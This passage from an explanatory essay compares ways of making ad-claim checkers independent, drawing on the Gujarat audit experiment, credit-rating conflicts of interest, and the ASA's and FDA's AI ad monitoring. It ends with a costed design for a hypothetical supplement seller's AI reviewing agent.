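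Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up fewer than 10 percent of the regulator's actions when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70 percent when its pollution was above ten times the limit.

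The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not assigned it at random. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### Credit-rating agencies

A rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. On one $2.25 billion credit line, a downgrade of Disney from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. An agency that considered only Disney's finances would ignore this difference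 in cost.

When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance that an agency would issue one in a given quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, or 26 percent of the average. The effect was stronger for clients likely to be more profitable for the agency.

One possible explanation is that borrowers with more to lose hide bad news from the agencies. Herpfer and Maturana tested this using a collapse in commodity prices that visibly hurt some borrowers, and the agencies were still reluctant to downgrade them. The researchers also compared the same loan at different times, which makes it less likely that the result is explained by healthier companies choosing different contracts.

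The two largest agencies later settled with the American government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and promised impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the bias in ratings of these corporate loans weakened afterward. They also found that the banks making the loans charged more when the agency's conflict was larger, but investors who later bought the loans did not get the same compensation. A shopper reading a supplement ad is in an even weaker position than those investors.

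Having someone else pay for the checker would not necessarily make it more reliable. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three credit rating agencies paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Of the borrower-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) points out that investors can also be biased, because those who already own a company's debt may want a flattering rating. Similarly, if Larkmoor's competitors paid for its checker, they would gain from false alarms.

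Selling other services to the same customer can also affect a checker's judgment. Baghai and Becker (2018) found in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* that credit rating agencies in India gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them. Those companies defaulted more often, and both effects grew with the amount paid. A software vendor that sells Larkmoor both a writing tool and a compliance tool has a similar reason to keep the customer happy.

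### What changes when the checker is an AI

Who controls the reviewing agent's instructions and blocking threshold matters more than which model it uses. A plant in Gujarat that wanted a lenient report had to find a lenient auditor, but Larkmoor's marketing director can make the agent lenient in a minute by raising the threshold from 30 to 60 percent or telling it to accept any claim that cites a study. Assigning Larkmoor a model at random would achieve little if the director could still change the instructions or threshold.

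Flat pay also has to be adapted for AI checkers. The vendor, unlike the model, wants to be hired again, and it may lose customers to a competitor if its product rejects more ads. A fixed contract that the seller can't cancel over an unwelcome verdict would reduce the pressure to approve ads. Low fees are less of a problem than in Gujarat, because an automated check may cost only a few cents. But having an expert read the studies is expensive, so someone may be tempted to skip it.

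Rechecks carry over best, and the timing is easier. Pollution changes from day to day, so the engineers had to visit within a couple of weeks. An ad, the evidence for it and the checker's settings can all stay on file, so an auditor can rerun the check a year later and compare the verdicts. Small differences may be chance, because a model's answers can vary between runs, but a large shift toward approval could mean that someone changed the instructions.

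However, the engineers in Gujarat could measure the truth with an instrument, whereas experts often disagree about what an ad implies, as they did over POM's juice. A recheck of marketing claims will therefore have errors of its own. The rechecker should also not be another copy of the seller's model, because a copy could repeat the original's mistakes.

### Seven arrangements compared

The table describes how each arrangement usually works. Rejected drafts can show whether a seller corrects false claims or only rewords them until one passes.

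| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who sees rejected drafts | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate in-house team | The seller | The seller | The team and its managers | Senior management |
| Outside vendor | The seller | The seller | The vendor and the seller | The seller |
| Industry self-regulation | The industry body | Companies in the industry, through fees or a levy | Usually nobody outside the seller | An appeal panel or a regulator |
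| Random audits | A regulator or trade body, by lot | A central fund | The auditor, if the rules require a log | Whoever runs the scheme |
| Public ad library | Nobody, since anyone can search it | The platform, and people who give their time | Nobody | The platform, which can ignore complaints |
| Court-appointed monitor | The court | Usually the company | The monitor, if the order allows it | The court |
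| Regulator's AI monitoring | The regulator | Taxpayers or the industry | Usually nobody outside the seller | The regulator's staff, and then a court or appeal panel |

A separate in-house team keeps most of the advantages of self-checking. Some evidence suggests that separation helps even when one company pays everyone. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, which found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. At Larkmoor, the compliance employee would need to report to the owner instead of the marketing director and earn no bonus on sales, though the owner could still overrule any rejection.

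An outside vendor may have more expertise than Larkmoor, but it depends on Larkmoor for its fee. Concern for its reputation can still give the vendor a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's flawed market. A vendor's reputation will protect buyers only if someone other than the seller, such as a retailer or an insurer, cares which vendor approved the ad.

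Under industry self-regulation, a company can't dismiss the checker. A broker pays FINRA's filing fee whatever the verdict. In Britain, a separate body collects a small levy from advertisers to fund the ASA, an arrangement similar to Gujarat's central fund. The ASA's American counterpart, the National Advertising Division, can't force a company to change an ad, but it can refer the case to the FTC. The main weakness is that a review can take so long that a short advertising campaign ends first. In 2025, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review material already in use, down from 38 in 2023.

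Random audits have the strongest experimental support, although the experiment was about pollution. The seller can keep its fast internal check, because an outsider doesn't have to read every draft. But someone with authority over many sellers has to assign the auditors, collect the money and act on the results.

Public ad libraries are cheap to use and open to people the seller can't influence. Journalists used Meta's library to find Medvi's invented doctors. But the library contains only ads that ran on the platform, so it omits emails, affiliates' own websites and the evidence behind each claim. The platform also controls what the search results include.

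A court-appointed monitor, which Rhode Island wants for Meta, can have the most power of any checker here, because a judge can order the company to hand over rejected drafts, internal messages and the checker's settings. But a monitor usually starts work after years of harm and oversees only one company. Courts are also unlikely to appoint one for a seller as small as Larkmoor.

### Regulators' own AI

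The ASA's AI system processed 59.6 million ads in 2025, up from 28 million the year before, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* reports that the system contributed to 68 formal rulings, 23 percent of the year's total. The ASA now devotes 45 percent of its regulatory resources to looking for problems itself and 38 percent to complaints and other reactive work. In 2012 the figures were 5 and 67 percent, according to RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report*.

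More scanning did not lead to more corrections. Companies amended or removed 22,383 ads in 2025 because of the ASA's work, 34 percent fewer than in 2024. AI identified 94 percent of the 2024 cases, according to Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads in 2024*. Advertisers may have become more careful, or the ASA may have scanned ads on topics with fewer violations. These totals can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include the violations the system missed.

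All but 399 of the 22,383 ads corrected in 2025 were for prescription-only medicines, which British companies may not advertise to the public. A checker can often spot that violation from the drug's name, without reading a trial, so the ASA's success with these ads is little evidence of how well its system would judge Larkmoor's capsule.

The ASA has tried its system on less clear-cut rules. According to The Spirits Business, in early 2025 a language model examined nearly 6,000 alcohol-related ads and flagged almost half of the ads for alcohol-free products as potential breaches. That result could reflect a serious compliance problem in the industry or many false alarms, which would create unnecessary work for the ASA's experts.

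The FDA has disclosed less. In September 2025 the agency said it was "already implementing AI and other tech-enabled tools" to find and review drug ads. AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils 'crackdown' on DTC drug advertising* notes that the agency gave no further details at the time. Latham & Watkins said AI could help the agency cope with a smaller staff, but warned that it might also put more errors into the agency's letters.

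At a 2026 conference, FDA officials acknowledged using AI in connection with letters about promotional materials, according to Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, although officials had said publicly that the agency was not using it for enforcement. One official, Steven Musser, said an AI tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering which studies were better. That would be a serious weakness in a checker of health claims, which should, for example, give POM's study of 19 patients much less weight than the trial of 289.

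Turow advises companies to run their material through AI before the FDA does. Real Chemistry, a healthcare marketing agency, already sells a tool that compares drug ads with problems the FDA has raised in its letters. Such checks could remove many violations before anyone sees them. But companies could also learn which wording gets past the FDA's software, and more violations could then escape both systems. The FDA can limit this risk by having people review a random sample of the ads its software did not flag.

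Larkmoor would mostly escape the FDA's monitoring of drug ads, because the FTC has primary responsibility for supplement advertising.

### A design for Larkmoor

The Gujarat results suggest that Larkmoor should keep its internal check, which is fast and close to the evidence, but that someone else should choose and pay the person who rechecks it.

First, an independent scientist would get the study report directly from the laboratory and list the claims that the evidence supports. The reviewing agent would then compare every draft with that list. It would use a model from a different vendor than the drafting agent's. The compliance employee would control the reviewing agent's instructions and threshold, and the system would log every change and every rejected draft.

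A trade association would then draw an outside reviewer at random from a panel and pay the reviewer a flat fee from a fund that all its members pay into. The reviewer would choose a random sample from the log. A second expert would recheck a fifth of that sample, and the association would pay accurate reviewers more the following year.

Suppose Larkmoor drafts 12,000 claims a year and 10 percent are false. As in the earlier example, the reviewing agent misses 20 percent of the false claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful ones. It then approves 10,500 claims, including 240 false ones, and flags 1,500. The prices below are guesses.

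| Task | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist reads the evidence and writes the list | 40 hours at $150 | $6,000 |
| AI checks every draft | 12,000 checks at 10 cents | $1,200 |
| AI scans 50 affiliates' pages daily | 18,250 scans at 10 cents | $1,825 |
| Employee reviews flagged drafts | 1,500 drafts, 5 minutes each, at $50 an hour | $6,250 |
| Outside reviewer rechecks 600 approved and 100 rejected drafts | 10 minutes each, at $150 an hour | $17,500 |
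| Second expert rechecks 140 of those | 10 minutes each, at $150 an hour | $3,500 |
| Total | | $36,275 |

The outside reviewer would expect to find about 14 false claims among the 600 approved claims it rechecks. A sample of that size would estimate the share of false claims to within about 1.2 percentage points. Precision depends mainly on sample size, so a seller with ten times as many ads could learn as much from 600 claims. But each approved claim would have only a 6 percent chance of being rechecked. Matching Gujarat's 20 percent would mean rechecking 2,100 approved claims, raising the reviewer's bill from $17,500 to $55,000.

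The scientist's list is probably the best value in the table. Larkmoor has never tested its capsule, so it cannot lawfully claim, in any wording, that the capsule lowers blood sugar. One expert can establish this in a few days, and the reviewing agent then only has to recognize the claim however it is worded. That is still difficult when the claim is implied, but easier than judging the science again for every draft.

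Larkmoor has little financial reason to pay for the outside rechecks, which cost $21,000 including the second expert. If they led to changes that halved the agent's miss rate, 120 fewer false claims would reach buyers each year. At the $180 per false claim assumed in an earlier example, buyers would save $21,600, slightly more than the rechecks cost. But Larkmoor and the other members would pay the bill, and Larkmoor might also lose sales. A voluntary scheme would therefore tend to attract the sellers who need it least, unless platforms, retailers or regulators required sellers to join before advertising health products.

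Without such a scheme, Larkmoor would have to hire its own reviewer. It could sign a fixed two-year contract, pay in advance and have the reviewer report to the owner, but it would still have chosen the reviewer. The recheck also depends on the log, which Larkmoor's lawyers may advise keeping as short as possible in case a plaintiff uses it in court. A regulator could ease this concern by giving some credit to sellers who keep full logs and correct the errors they find.

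Even the full design would miss some false claims. Affiliates can make claims in private messages that no scan reaches, or change a page between scans. An ad platform's AI can rewrite a headline after Larkmoor approves it, unless Larkmoor turns that feature off. The laboratory may send every report it has without knowing about an unfavorable trial that Larkmoor ran elsewhere.

The other gap is that accurate checking may change little without penalties. In Gujarat, better audits mainly changed the behavior of plants that could expect severe punishment, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Larkmoor's exaggerations are more like a reading slightly over the limit than one ten times over it. An accurate report that the capsule's ads exaggerate might change nothing unless the association suspended Larkmoor, a retailer dropped the product or the FTC looked into them.
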